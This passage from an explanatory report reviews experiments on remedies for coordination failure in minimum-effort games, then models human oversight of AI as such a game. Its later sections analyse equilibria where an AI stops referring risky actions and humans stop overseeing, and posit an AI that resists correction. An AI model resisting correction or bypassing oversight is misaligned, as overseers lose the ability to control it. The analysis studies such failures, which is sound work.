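When the newcomers did not know the record, all three groups dropped below 7 by the time they had four members and reached 1 by the time they had eight. In each of these groups, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round, so one nervous newcomer cannot explain the drop.

The statistical evidence for the contrast in the table is weaker than it looks. If each group counts as one observation, the one-tailed p-value is just under 0.10 for the comparison with groups that started large and about 0.07 for the comparison with uninformed newcomers. In four of the five groups that had succeeded until then, the minimum also fell in one of the last two rounds, apparently because a few students changed their choices when the experiment was about to end.

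Even so, more than half of the informed groups were still above the lowest effort, though they had the same payoffs and number of players as the groups that started large. This is history dependence in a large group, which Crawford had not found in the 1990 data. The history that produced it was unusual, because the players had a record of high effort under exactly these payoffs and had built most of it while the group was still small.

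### Why newcomers must know the record

Suppose eleven players have all been choosing 7 and a twelfth joins them. If the eleven are sure of one another, then to keep choosing 7, each only has to think that the newcomer is more likely than not to choose it too. Adding players one at a time helps because the existing players are unsure about only one person at each step. If three newcomers joined at once, the existing players would need to be 79% confident in each. In a group of twelve strangers, each player would need to be 94% confident in each of the other eleven.

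A newcomer who has watched the others choose 7 for ten rounds can expect them to choose it again. But the others also need to know that she has watched. If she arrives uninformed, they have to guess what a stranger would choose, and only 31% of the students in the large groups in the 1990 experiments opened with 7. Even players with a perfect record then have a reason to lower their own effort. The pairs in Weber's uninformed groups had records about as good as those in the informed groups, so past success was not enough unless the whole group shared the knowledge of it.

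Weber formalizes the argument by adding newcomers to Crawford's learning model, in which variation among the players' guesses pulls the minimum down. If the guesses follow a bell curve, the lowest of two lies about 0.6 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of twelve about 1.6. Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation starts at one step of effort and shrinks by a tenth each round. In a group that starts with twelve players, the minimum is then about 1.6 steps below the average in the first round. If a group instead grows to twelve players by round 18, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.17, and the minimum is less than 0.3 steps below the average.

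Uninformed newcomers undo this advantage, because their arrival makes everyone less certain again. Weber proves that if all newcomers know the record, a growing group is likely to have higher efforts in every round than one that starts at full size, and slower growth does better than faster growth. Neither result guarantees that the group will stay above the lowest effort permanently.

Adding a member still risked lowering the group's minimum effort. Weber counted 34 falls in the minimum across the growing groups, and 24 of them came in a round when somebody joined. In one group, the minimum fell by one step several times as the group grew. Some members seem to have learned to expect this, and began to lower their effort in advance.

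In a further experiment, Weber let a student acting as manager decide when to add players. All four managers added people too quickly at first, and the minimum dropped. Two of them started over, grew their groups more slowly, and reached 12 players with minimums of 6 and 7. In one of the managed groups, the players came to expect the minimum to fall whenever somebody joined and to rise by one step in every other round. In the later rounds, all twelve followed this rule exactly. A shared history can therefore establish not only a level of effort but also a pattern of change, though not necessarily a good one.

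### Letting players choose whom they depend on

Weber controlled when people joined but gave the players no say over whom they played with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, gave them that choice. Students in Maastricht played 30 rounds in fixed groups of 8 or 24, with the same relative payoffs as in the 1990 experiments. In the version with choice, each student picked an effort every round and also marked which of the others they wanted to interact with. Two students interacted only if both had marked each other. A student with m partners in a group of n earned, in points,

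m/(n − 1) · [20 · (lowest effort among the student and their partners) − 10 · (own effort) + 60].

The factor in front lowers the payoff of students who have few partners. A student who interacts with everyone gets the ordinary payoff, and one who interacts with nobody gets nothing. Students could look up everyone's past efforts, including those of people they had not interacted with.

In theory, the freedom to choose partners should not have helped. It adds a huge number of equilibria, since the group can split into clusters that each settle on their own effort. Riedl and colleagues also analysed players who usually choose the best reply to the last round but occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, these players all interact with one another and choose the lowest effort, whether or not they can choose their partners.

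In the laboratory it made an enormous difference:

| | Groups | Average effort, all rounds | Average group minimum, all rounds | Group earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 players, no choice of partner | 8 | 4.00 | 2.93 | 630 |
| 8 players, choice of partner | 10 | 6.85 | 6.27 | 913 |
| 24 players, no choice of partner | 3 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1,493 |
| 24 players, choice of partner | 3 | 6.83 | 5.41 | 2,444 |

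Nine of the ten groups of eight that could choose partners reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. This is the strongest positive result in the literature on remedies, although the comparison groups of the same size also did fairly well, and three of those eight groups reached 7 for part of the experiment. The contrast is clearer in groups of 24, where the minimum was 1 in every round when people could not choose partners. When they could, everyone in two of the three groups chose 7 from round 10 until shortly before the end. Earnings over the whole experiment were 64% higher with partner choice in the groups of 24 and 45% higher in the groups of eight.

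The mechanism was the exclusion of low performers. Students dropped 38.5% of partners who had made the lowest effort in their neighbourhood, but dropped a partner whose effort had been at least as high as their own in only 0.6% of cases. Between 70% and 80% of the low performers who were dropped had raised their effort by the next round, and most kept asking to be let back in. In the groups of 24, the share of possible links in use fell to 59% in the third round but was above 97% from round 11 onwards. After everyone had chosen 7 for a while, no low performers remained to be excluded.

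Dropping a low performer can raise a student's earnings immediately. If seven students in a group of eight choose 7 and one chooses 1, each of the seven earns 10 points by interacting with everyone, but 111 points (six sevenths of 130) if they all drop the eighth. If instead two students choose 6 and the rest choose 7, a student who drops both earns 93 points rather than 110. In slightly more than half of the cases where students excluded someone, they earned less in the short run, so many of them seem to have accepted a loss to encourage better behaviour later.

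Exclusion also makes the lowest effort unsafe, because a player who chooses 1 may end up alone and earn nothing. The remedy therefore works partly by changing the payoffs. It requires players who can see who is holding the group back and can exclude only that person. Riedl and colleagues point out that people often can't do this. For example, someone with one bad neighbour can move to another street only by leaving the good neighbours too.

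Exclusion did not work on everyone. In the third group of 24, one student repeatedly returned to low effort, and some of the others eventually stopped interacting with that student for good. This student then kept the group's minimum low, but most members no longer depended on them.

### Raising the bonus after a group has failed

Slow growth is no help to a group that is already large and already failing, as Weber acknowledges. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether money could rescue such groups. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four, whose members the instructions described as employees of a firm. Each student chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task and earned, in experimental pesetas,

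200 − 5 · (own hours) + B · (lowest hours in the group),

where B is the bonus rate. After each round the students saw all four choices but not who had made them. They learned the bonus for the next ten rounds only when those rounds were about to begin.

The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds, which gives a cost ratio of five sixths. Brandts and Cooper chose this low figure because they wanted the groups to fail, and most did. By round 10, 45 of the 58 groups had a minimum of 0, and in 26 of them all four students chose 0. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 for most groups and left it at 6 for the rest. Average hours developed as follows, including the few groups that had not failed:

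| Bonus in rounds 11–20 | Cost ratio | Confidence needed in each of the other three | Average hours, rounds 11–15 | Average hours, rounds 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no change) | 0.83 | 94% | 14.6 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 85% | 29.4 | 32.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 79% | 24.2 | 34.7 |
| 14 | 0.36 | 71% | 26.7 | 25.7 |

Groups whose bonus did not increase also tried harder for a few rounds when the new block began, as the Copenhagen groups did after a restart. Their average rose from 9 hours to 16, but their minimum did not rise, and by round 15 the improvement had gone. Increasing the bonus had a lasting effect. Of the 38 groups that had a minimum of 0 in round 10 and then received a larger bonus, 15 had all four students at 40 hours by round 20, while 11 still had a minimum of 0.

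The groups that recovered seldom did so immediately. In round 11 nearly every student in the failed groups chose more than 0, but choices of 10 and 20 hours were almost as common as choices of 40. Over the following rounds, the students who had chosen higher effort either led the others to raise theirs or gave up and lowered their own. Which happened depended partly on how many students had immediately raised their effort by at least two levels. The minimum in round 20 averaged 16 hours in groups where only one student had done so and 30 hours in groups where all four had. With 38 groups, this relationship just misses significance at the 5% level.

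Cautious students who responded late were as important as the bold ones. In the failed groups, students who still chose 0 in round 11 chose 14 hours on average in round 12. Brandts and Cooper compared this with a learning model in which some players look ahead and try to influence others. They had fitted the model to the rounds before the increase. The simulated players who chose 0 in round 11 chose only 2.6 hours in round 12, and their groups failed again.

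Logit equilibrium, which had predicted the direction of the effort-cost results in pairs and groups of three, also did poorly here. It predicted average effort between 12.6 and 14.1 hours under the larger bonuses, but the actual averages for rounds 11 to 20 were between 26 and 31. In both models, players respond to the payoffs of one or two rounds, whereas the students seem to have recognised that the whole group could move to a better equilibrium and stay there.

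### Why small increases worked as well as large ones

A bonus of 14 had produced the lowest effort of the three larger bonuses by rounds 16 to 20, though common sense suggests it should have worked best. Seven of the 24 failed groups that received it had all four students at 40 hours in round 20, compared with 8 of the 14 groups that received a bonus of 8 or 10.

Brandts and Cooper explain this by treating the increase mainly as a signal. After ten rounds the students understood the payoff table and knew they would all be better off at 40 hours, but they had no occasion on which each could expect the others to raise their hours. A public increase in the bonus of any size provides that occasion. On this view, an employer should announce the increase to everyone at once and say openly that it is meant to help them coordinate.

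The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the signal from that of the change in payoffs. When a group moves from 0 to 40 hours, each student gains 40 pesetas per round with a bonus of 6 and 120 with a bonus of 8, so even the smallest increase in the bonus tripled the reward for success. It also lowered the confidence a student needed in each of the others from 94% to 85%. Perhaps the payoffs do need to improve somewhat, and a bonus of 8 is already enough.

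The evidence that large bonuses do harm is also weak. The difference between 14 and 10 is only weakly significant under the more cautious of Brandts and Cooper's two statistical methods, and the difference between 14 and 8 is not significant. Brandts and Cooper speculate that students who were already earning a lot may have made less effort to work out how to earn more. The potential function does not settle the question, because even with a bonus of 14 the cost ratio stayed above the threshold of one quarter for groups of four.

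### What remained after the bonus was cut

For 19 of the groups that had received a bonus of 14, Brandts and Cooper lowered the bonus in round 21. When they cut it to 10, the average minimum rose. When they cut it to 6, the average minimum fell sharply but stayed well above its level in the first ten rounds. Payoffs at 6 were identical to those in the first ten rounds, so the difference must come from what the students had experienced in between. This is direct evidence of history dependence in groups of four.

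Groups responded differently to the cut, which the average doesn't show. Ten groups went back to a bonus of 6, and eight of them had a minimum above 0 just before the cut. In two of the eight, all four students stayed at 40 hours. In the other six, at least one student immediately dropped below the group's previous minimum. Two of these groups recovered because the remaining students held their effort steady until the others raised theirs again. The other four settled at lower levels after more students reduced their effort. A successful group therefore had about an even chance of keeping its level once the original bonus returned.

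The second asymmetry is that raising the bonus changed behaviour far more than lowering it did. At a bonus of 6, a student whose group is at 40 hours earns 240 pesetas, and can guarantee 200 by dropping to 0. Staying at 40 is the better choice if the student is at least 83% sure that all three others will do the same. It is hard to be that sure of strangers, but much easier with three people who have just chosen 40 hours for several rounds running. Students in a group at 0 would need to be just as sure of each other to climb to 40 at that bonus, and their history gives them no reason to be.

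The large groups of 1990, by contrast, did not keep up their high effort once it was no longer free. Group size is one likely reason. Another is that choosing 7 when it costs nothing is weak evidence of what a person will do when it is costly. The students in Barcelona and Cleveland had seen one another choose their hours when each hour cost them money, and that cost stayed the same when the reward changed.

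From the firm's point of view, a temporary increase is much cheaper than a permanent one. The firm in this experiment earned

100 + (60 − 4B) · (lowest hours in the group).

When everyone worked 40 hours, the employer earned 260 pesetas per round with a bonus of 14 and 1,540 with a bonus of 6. When the minimum was 0 hours, the employer earned 100 whatever the bonus. An employer who raises the bonus for ten rounds and then lowers it again could therefore earn much more in the long run, provided the group keeps its effort high after the bonus falls.

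### Leaders who speak first or act first

Unlike bonuses, which change the payoffs, messages and leaders are meant to change what players expect of one another. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1992 that coordination in a two-person stag hunt improved when one player could announce an intention beforehand, and improved further when both could. Letting all players announce an intended effort has also raised efficiency in minimum-effort games with more players, although later work showed that the benefit depends on how clear the messages are and what they cost to send.

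Such successes came mostly from games in which high effort was not very risky. In *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015) tested two simple kinds of leadership in a game where it was much riskier. Groups of four played Brandts and Cooper's game with the bonus fixed at 6, and the computer picked one player at random to lead. In some groups the leader suggested a number of hours, then all four players chose at the same time, and the leader did not have to follow the suggestion. In others the leader chose first, and the other three saw that choice before making their own.

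In this game, a leader who acts first helps the followers only a little. Each follower is unsure about two other people instead of three, which lowers the confidence they need in each from 94% to 91%. The leader still has to rely on all three followers. A leader who only makes a suggestion does not reduce the number of uncertain choices. Either kind of leader can help by giving everyone the same number to aim for.

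Groups that had a leader from the first round did somewhat better than groups without one. After ten rounds, 4 of the 14 groups with a speaking leader and 5 of the 14 with a leader who moved first had a minimum above 0, compared with 3 of the 35 groups without a leader. Once the leader was gone, the number of successful groups fell from nine to six in the next round and to five by the end of the experiment. Some of the success had apparently depended on the leader's signal, because players did not trust the group's record enough without it.

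Leaders and followers both contributed to the failures. In the first round, 6 of the 14 leaders who made suggestions chose a different effort from the one they had suggested. Their suggestions averaged 30 hours and their own choices 21. Most followers matched the suggestion, so they lost earnings by working more hours than their leader.

Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. Most either matched the leader or chose 0 regardless. Among groups that had already failed, about 30% of followers would have chosen 0 in the first round of leadership even if the leader had suggested 40, and about 75% would have done so by the tenth. Even at 30%, about two groups in three would include at least one such follower if followers' responses were independent of each other, and one is enough to hold the minimum at 0. Leaders who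 chose more hours would therefore mostly have lost money.

Over the whole experiment, players earned less on average than the 200 points anyone could have secured by always choosing 0. A leader who chooses high effort can make things worse in the short run, because followers who raise their own effort lose money whenever somebody else does not.

### Making promises binding

Players have only limited reason to rely on a leader's suggestion if the leader is free to ignore it. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015) asked players of a coordination game to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth, and the players then exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50%. Messages became more truthful, and the players who received them trusted them more. The oath seems to have worked by making messages more believable, since it did not change the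 payoffs or force anyone to keep their word.

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) study a minimum-effort game in which players communicate before choosing and gradually commit to what they have said. Gradual commitment leaves the efficient outcome as the only prediction, whereas ordinary talk leaves all the equilibria in place because players may ignore it. In the experiment, gradual commitment raised players' payoffs significantly and led to more efficient outcomes than several kinds of nonbinding communication.

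When a single leader moves first, the leader's binding choice removes one source of doubt, but the followers remain uncertain about one another. If all the players can instead commit themselves step by step, each can see that the others are doing the same. The remedy works only if someone can enforce the commitments, and people in ordinary minimum-effort situations often cannot arrange that.

### Prevention and repair

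A remedy that works on newcomers may fail on people who have already disappointed one another. Dong and colleagues tested this directly by introducing leaders to some groups only after ten rounds without one. Because they used the same payoffs and group size as Brandts and Cooper, and similar feedback, we can set the two experiments side by side:

| Change after round 10 | Groups with a minimum of 0 in round 10 | Still at 0 in round 20 |
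|---|---|---|
| None (Dong and colleagues) | 5 | 5 |
| Leader suggests an effort (Dong and colleagues) | 14 | 14 |
| Leader chooses first (Dong and colleagues) | 13 | 13 |
| Larger bonus (Brandts and Cooper) | 38 | 11 |

This is the strongest negative result among the remedies. None of the 27 failed groups that received a leader had escaped by round 20, although average effort rose for a round or two after the leader appeared. The comparison with the bonus also bears on Brandts and Cooper's idea of a signal. Everyone notices a leader's arrival, and a suggestion of 40 hours is a more explicit signal than a change in the bonus. If failed groups needed only a signal, leaders should have rescued at least a few of them. At this cost ratio, failed groups seem to need better payoffs as well as a signal.

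Leaders may do better by writing freely to their group than by suggesting a single number. Dong and colleagues cite experiments by Brandts and others in which leaders who could write whatever they liked moved groups to higher effort. In that line of work, communication helped failed groups more than larger bonuses did. A leader who can explain a plan, answer doubts and appeal to the group may persuade the one cautious follower whom a number alone would not. Group size still limits what a leader can achieve. When Weber and others had a leader address large groups once, after two rounds of play, the groups did not reach high effort.

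Delay makes repair harder, but still possible. In one set of groups, Brandts and Cooper left the bonus at 6 for twenty rounds instead of ten before raising it to 14. The students responded just as strongly at first, but those who had raised their effort gave up sooner when others didn't follow. Effort ended somewhat lower than in groups that got the increase earlier, though this difference is significant only under the less conservative of the two statistical methods.

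Slow growth and partner choice have mainly been shown to prevent coordination failure, though both might also help repair it. Weber's groups started from successful pairs, and the students in Maastricht could choose their partners from the first round, before low effort had become a habit. The two managers who started over with fewer people and then grew slowly had, in effect, rebuilt a failed group from a small core. Exclusion likewise lets a few willing players form a smaller group within the larger one and admit the others later. In each case, a few people first coordinate on high effort, which takes less confidence in a small group, and the larger group then starts with their record of success.

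## The Oversight Game: asking and overseeing as a two-player minimum-effort game

A person supervising an AI system forms a group of two with it. In the laboratory, pairs did much better than larger groups, though not always, and their success depended on what each partner expected of the other. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model supervision as a game of this kind. They are partly concerned with what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control, in which people come to trust the AI more than they should, or it makes too many decisions for them to check, even though it doesn't fight its supervisors.

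### The rules and the shared reward

The model starts with an AI system whose training is finished and whose habits nobody can change. In every situation it has a default action. Overman and Bayati put a simple layer of control around it. At each step the AI chooses either to play, which means going ahead, or to ask, which means referring the action to a human. At the same moment the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. Together, the two choices determine what happens:

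| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | Default action | Default action |
| AI asks | Default action | Human's correction |

The correction can be a different action, approval of the default action, or a shutdown. It happens only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

Overman and Bayati have the two players choose simultaneously because, they argue, a person can't follow every decision in real time and so in practice decides in advance where to pay attention. An AI that always waited for permission would be of little use for automation.

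Both players receive the same reward at each step:

−λ · [the action is unsafe] − c_ask · [the AI asks] − c_over · [the human oversees],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for an unsafe action is λ, c_ask is the cost of interrupting the human, and c_over is the cost of the human's attention. The reward leaves out how well the AI does its original task, because the human may be unable to judge that. Overman and Bayati give the example of an amateur programmer with an advanced coding assistant. She can't write the code herself, but she can check simple rules, such as a ban on deleting important files.

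### The game at one risky step

Overman and Bayati study the game over many steps. They don't compare it with a minimum-effort game, so the comparison below is this report's interpretation of their rules.

Suppose the default action would do an expected harm of L, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it, and a correction would prevent all of this harm. Both players then receive:

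| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −L | −L − c_over |
| AI asks | −L − c_ask | −c_ask − c_over |

Now count asking and overseeing as an effort of 1, and playing and trusting as an effort of 0. If the AI's effort is x and the human's is y, the table becomes

L · min(x, y) − c_ask · x − c_over · y − L.

The formula uses the lower effort because a correction requires effort from both players. Apart from the constant at the end, it is the potential function of a two-player minimum-effort game in which L is the value of a unit of the minimum and the players may have different costs. In the standard game, each player's payoff is reduced only by the cost of their own effort, while here both costs are subtracted from both players' payoffs. This doesn't change either player's best choice, since neither controls the other's cost.

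If L is larger than both c_ask and c_over, the game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the deference equilibrium, the AI asks and the human oversees. An AI that switched to playing would save c_ask but cause a harm of L, and a human who switched to trusting would save c_over but let the same harm happen. In the neglect equilibrium, the AI plays and the human trusts. An AI that asked alone would incur c_ask for a request that nobody examined, and a human who oversaw alone would incur c_over watching for a request that never came.

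Asking is worthwhile for the AI if it thinks the probability that the human will oversee is above c_ask/L. Overseeing is worthwhile for the human if they think the probability that the AI will ask is above c_over/L. These thresholds are the cost ratios of the earlier experiments.

### Cheap and expensive oversight

In their first gridworld, a simulated maze with forbidden squares, Overman and Bayati set the penalty at 50, the cost of asking at 0.1 and the cost of overseeing at 0.05. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose both costs are 0.1 and the default action is certain to break the rule. Each player then loses 0.2 under deference and 50 under neglect. The AI does better by asking if the probability that the human oversees is above 0.2%, so it should ask even if it expects the human to oversee only once in 400 times.

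Attention can be much more expensive than that, for instance when an expert has to read thousands of lines of code. Suppose L is still 50, but each player's effort costs 30 and each pays only their own cost. The payoffs, with the AI's first, are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50, −50 | −50, −80 |
| AI asks | −80, −50 | −30, −30 |

Both players are better off by 20 under deference than under neglect, but each now needs to be more than 60% confident that the other will do their part. A player loses 20 by abandoning deference alone and 30 by abandoning neglect alone, so neglect is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In general, deference is risk-dominant only if L is larger than c_ask + c_over, and here the costs add up to 60, which is more than L. Laboratory results give some reason to worry about such a case, since pairs often fell short of high effort at cost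 ratios only slightly higher.

Under the shared reward, the same costs give each player −60 for deference, because both costs count against both players, and −50 for neglect. Neglect is still an equilibrium, but it is now the better one, so players who settle on it have not failed to coordinate. Deference is better for both exactly when L exceeds c_ask + c_over, which is also when it is risk-dominant, so the better equilibrium is never the riskier one. A designer can build this reward into an AI, but can't make a human supervisor treat the AI's costs as her own.

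Overman and Bayati also study a version with private costs, in which asking costs the AI 0.05 and overseeing costs the human 0.5. With a harm of 50, the AI needs to see only a 0.1% chance that the human will oversee for asking to be worthwhile, and the human needs to see only a 1% chance that the AI will ask for overseeing to be worthwhile. This version is still far from the high-cost case.

The probability of harm matters as much as the penalty, because the expected loss L is their product. In one of Overman and Bayati's scenarios, a user asks an AI to let party guests in through a smart lock from 8 pm but doesn't say when their access should end. Overman and Bayati put the chance of a harmful mistake at 75% and the penalty at 40, so L is 30. If asking and overseeing each cost 3, a player needs to be about 10% confident that the other will do its part before doing its own is worthwhile.

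The required confidence also depends on how well the human corrects errors. If the human catches only half of them, a correction prevents a harm of L/2 on average, and the required confidence doubles. With a harm of 50 and private costs of 30, each player's effort could then prevent an expected harm of at most 25, which is less than its private cost, so neglect would be the only equilibrium. Overman and Bayati raise the related problem that a human who doesn't understand the task may only be able to prevent a disaster by stopping all progress, which may discourage the AI from asking.

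### Larger penalties and the order of moves

Neglect remains an equilibrium however large the penalty for unsafe actions is, because a player who makes an effort alone doesn't prevent any harm. A larger penalty does mean that each player needs less confidence that the other will make an effort before making one too.

The same argument applies to the game with many steps. If the human always trusts, the default action goes ahead whatever the AI chooses, so asking only lowers the shared reward. Overseeing likewise only lowers it if the AI always plays. Always playing and always trusting is therefore an equilibrium of every Oversight Game with this shared reward. A larger penalty makes this equilibrium worse. At a single risky step, the loss under neglect is L/(c_ask + c_over) times that under deference, or 250 times in the example with low c_ask and c_over.

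Letting the human see the request before deciding whether to oversee would help more. Suppose both players also know that deference is better for both of them, which under the shared reward means that L exceeds c_ask + c_over. A human who receives a request will then oversee, and an AI that foresees this will ask. In the laboratory, leaders who moved first did little to help groups of four, because each follower still had to rely on the other followers, but here the human is the only follower.

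When deference is the better outcome, neglect therefore depends on the human having to commit attention before knowing whether the AI will ask. This assumption fairly describes a company that decides in the morning how many reviewers to put on duty, but it fits less well when an assistant stops and waits for its user to answer.

Overman and Bayati show that the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model of whether a robot lets a person switch it off, is a special case of the Oversight Game in which the human always oversees and can only approve or shut down. Because the human's effort is fixed, this special case has no neglect equilibrium.

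### What the theorems guarantee

Overman and Bayati's main results concern Markov potential games, which extend the potential function to games played over many steps. Each player has a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1. If the players share a reward, their common value serves as the potential.

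Overman and Bayati prove in their local alignment theorem that if the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one situation, the human doesn't lose. The AI's gain equals the rise in the potential. The human's value is the potential plus a part that depends only on the AI's policy, and their ask-burden assumption is that this part doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. The assumption rules out a human who enjoys being asked for its own sake, and it holds automatically when the human and the AI share a reward.

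The theorem holds the human's policy fixed, which limits what we can conclude from it about neglect. Suppose the human trusts in the earlier example where asking takes little effort. If the AI asks, both players get −50.1. If it switches to playing, both get −50, so both gain, as the theorem guarantees. But the pair is then in the neglect equilibrium, where each player is 49.8 worse off than under deference. Changes that are each harmless given what the other player is doing can still lead to the worse equilibrium.

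Overman and Bayati extend the result to players whose rewards differ by private amounts of at most κ. A switch that benefits the AI can then lower the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). This guarantee can be weak. With a private penalty of κ = 0.5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, as in their first gridworld, the bound is 200, the same loss as four safety violations.

A further theorem describes a safe equilibrium. Among all pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action, consider one with the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing. Neither player can improve on it alone without making an unsafe action possible. Overman and Bayati also prove that if the penalty is large enough, any pair of policies that maximises the potential is safe and spends as little as possible on oversight. "Large enough" here means above

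(c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ) · η),

where η is a lower limit on the chance that an unsafe pair of policies leads to at least one violation.

In the example where asking and overseeing take little effort, this confirms that deference is the highest peak of the potential. Neglect is a lower peak, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the two the players will reach.

For that, Overman and Bayati rely on a convergence result from *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021). In that paper, each player independently and repeatedly adjusts their own policy in the direction that most increases their own value. From any starting policies, the players reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. The proof shows that the separate adjustments together amount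 to gradient ascent on the potential.

Leonardos and colleagues point out that players who only ever increase the potential can stop at a local maximum instead of the global one. They leave open which equilibria most starting points lead to, though they mention that in some ordinary potential games most lead to equilibria without randomisation. Even if the same held here, it would not show whether players end up at deference or neglect, because neither involves randomisation.

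### Where learning leads from different starting points

For a single risky step we can work out the basins of attraction. Let x be the probability that the AI asks and y the probability that the human oversees. If both players learn at the same rate in small steps, x changes in proportion to L·y − c_ask and y in proportion to L·x − c_over. They end at deference if, at the start,

x + y > (c_ask + c_over)/L,

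and at neglect if the sum is smaller. It makes no difference whether the costs are shared or private.

| | L = 50, costs of 0.1 | L = 50, costs of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sum needed for deference | 0.004 | 1.2 |
| Share of all starting points that lead to neglect | below 0.001% | 68% |
| Outcome if both start at 50% | deference | neglect |

When oversight takes a lot of effort, the outcome depends heavily on early behaviour. Suppose the AI starts by asking 90% of the time. If the human starts by overseeing 20% of the time, the two rates sum to 1.1 and the pair ends at neglect. If the human starts at 40%, the sum is 1.3. The AI asks less often at first, because 40% is below the 60% it needs, but the human responds to the frequent requests by overseeing more, and the pair ends at deference.

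When oversight takes little effort, almost any starting point leads to deference, which is consistent with the safe outcomes of Overman and Bayati's training runs. The calculation assumes that both players know how large the harm is and respond to it accurately, but a human who has never seen the AI cause harm may not.

### A danger that only the AI can see

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each player information the other lacks. The AI knows whether its proposed action is dangerous, and the human knows how much she values each possible result. They still share one reward and choose between the same options. Overseeing now carries a penalty only when the AI has asked, so a human who is willing to oversee incurs none while she waits.

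In Tong's main example, a robot in a warehouse proposes a fast, long-reach grasp to take an item from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor can't see this. She knows only that such a grasp turns out to be hazardous 30% of the time. The possible results are:

| Result | Value to the operator | Chance if hazardous | Chance if safe |
|---|---|---|---|
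| Stack topples | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item drops | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0% | 80% |

A hazardous grasp is therefore worth −840 on average and a safe one +430. From the operator's point of view, letting the robot go ahead is worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49.

Stopping the robot is worth 0, so she prefers to let it continue. She would stop it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

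Asking costs 100 and overseeing is free. If the operator doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger, she will still put the chance of a hazard at 0.30 after the robot asks, and will let the grasp go ahead. The robot foresees this, so it doesn't ask. The hazardous grasp then costs 840 on average, although the robot knew about the danger and the operator could have stopped it for free.

The failure disappears if both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. A request then raises the operator's estimated probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the grasp. The robot is still unsure whether she would want to stop it, because some operators would want the grasp to go ahead despite the hazard. Tong puts the chance that she would want to stop it at 50%. When there is a hazard, asking therefore avoids an average loss of 420 but incurs a loss of 100. Asking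 would be worthwhile if that chance were anything above about 12%, however rare hazards are.

This is neglect rather than distrust, since the operator relies on the robot more than she should and the robot would let her stop it. In the Oversight Game, too, the AI has no reason to resist correction and the human doesn't want to restrict the AI. In both cases, each side holds back because its effort seems pointless without the other's, but the human's reason differs. In Overman and Bayati's model, the human doesn't want to make an effort to oversee that may be wasted, while Tong's operator doesn't know what a request means. Letting the warehouse operator see the request before she decides would therefore not be enough unless it also changed her estimate of the danger.

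One objection is that a sensible operator would wonder why the robot gave up 100 in payoff to ask, and would conclude that something was wrong. Tong answers that people may not draw this conclusion if nobody has explained the rule to them, or if the interface doesn't present a request as a warning. Frequent requests can also weaken the signal. Suppose the robot always asks about hazardous grasps and sometimes about safe ones. By Bayes' rule, an operator with Tong's payoffs should still stop the robot when it asks, as long as it asks about fewer than 84% of safe grasps. A more reliable robot must be more selective. If only 5% of its grasps were hazardous, the limit would fall to about 10%.

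### What the operator learns over time

Tong also examines whether repeated rounds can correct the problem when the same hazard persists, since the operator may learn from accidents. In the warehouse, one grasp is enough to change her behaviour, but it costs 840 on average. Nine in ten hazardous grasps topple a stack or drop an item, which safe grasps never do. Even a normal pick is twice as likely under a hazard, so it raises her estimated probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 0.46, above the level at which she would step in.

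Less visible hazards take longer to discover. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds depends on how far the operator's initial estimate is from the threshold and how informative each result is. If her initial estimate is 5%, the threshold is still 34%, and a hazard raises the chance of a severe fault from 10% to 20%, Tong's formula gives an expected wait of 51 to 67 grasps.

The robot can speed this up by asking, even though the operator will ignore its first request. In this version, she understands that the robot asks only about hazards, but she applies what she has learned only from the next round onwards. Like an early high effort in a fixed pair, the first request is made for its effect on later rounds. Tong proves that asking in every round beats never asking if the chance that the operator would want to stop the grasp is above the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor,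 γ. With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from about 12% to about 13%. Tong doesn't establish whether early requests are better than waiting for the operator to learn from results. Either way, the hazardous grasp goes ahead at least once before she steps in, so neither approach prevents an irreversible first accident.

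## Games in which human and AI distrust confirm each other

In the neglect equilibrium, neither side harms the other. The outcome can be worse if the AI can resist correction and the human can restrict the AI, because each side's steps to protect itself give the other a reason to do the same.

The following game, made up for illustration, has this structure. The AI accepts correction or resists it, and the human grants the AI latitude or restricts it. The AI's payoff comes first:

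| | Human grants latitude | Human restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI accepts correction | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| AI resists correction | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

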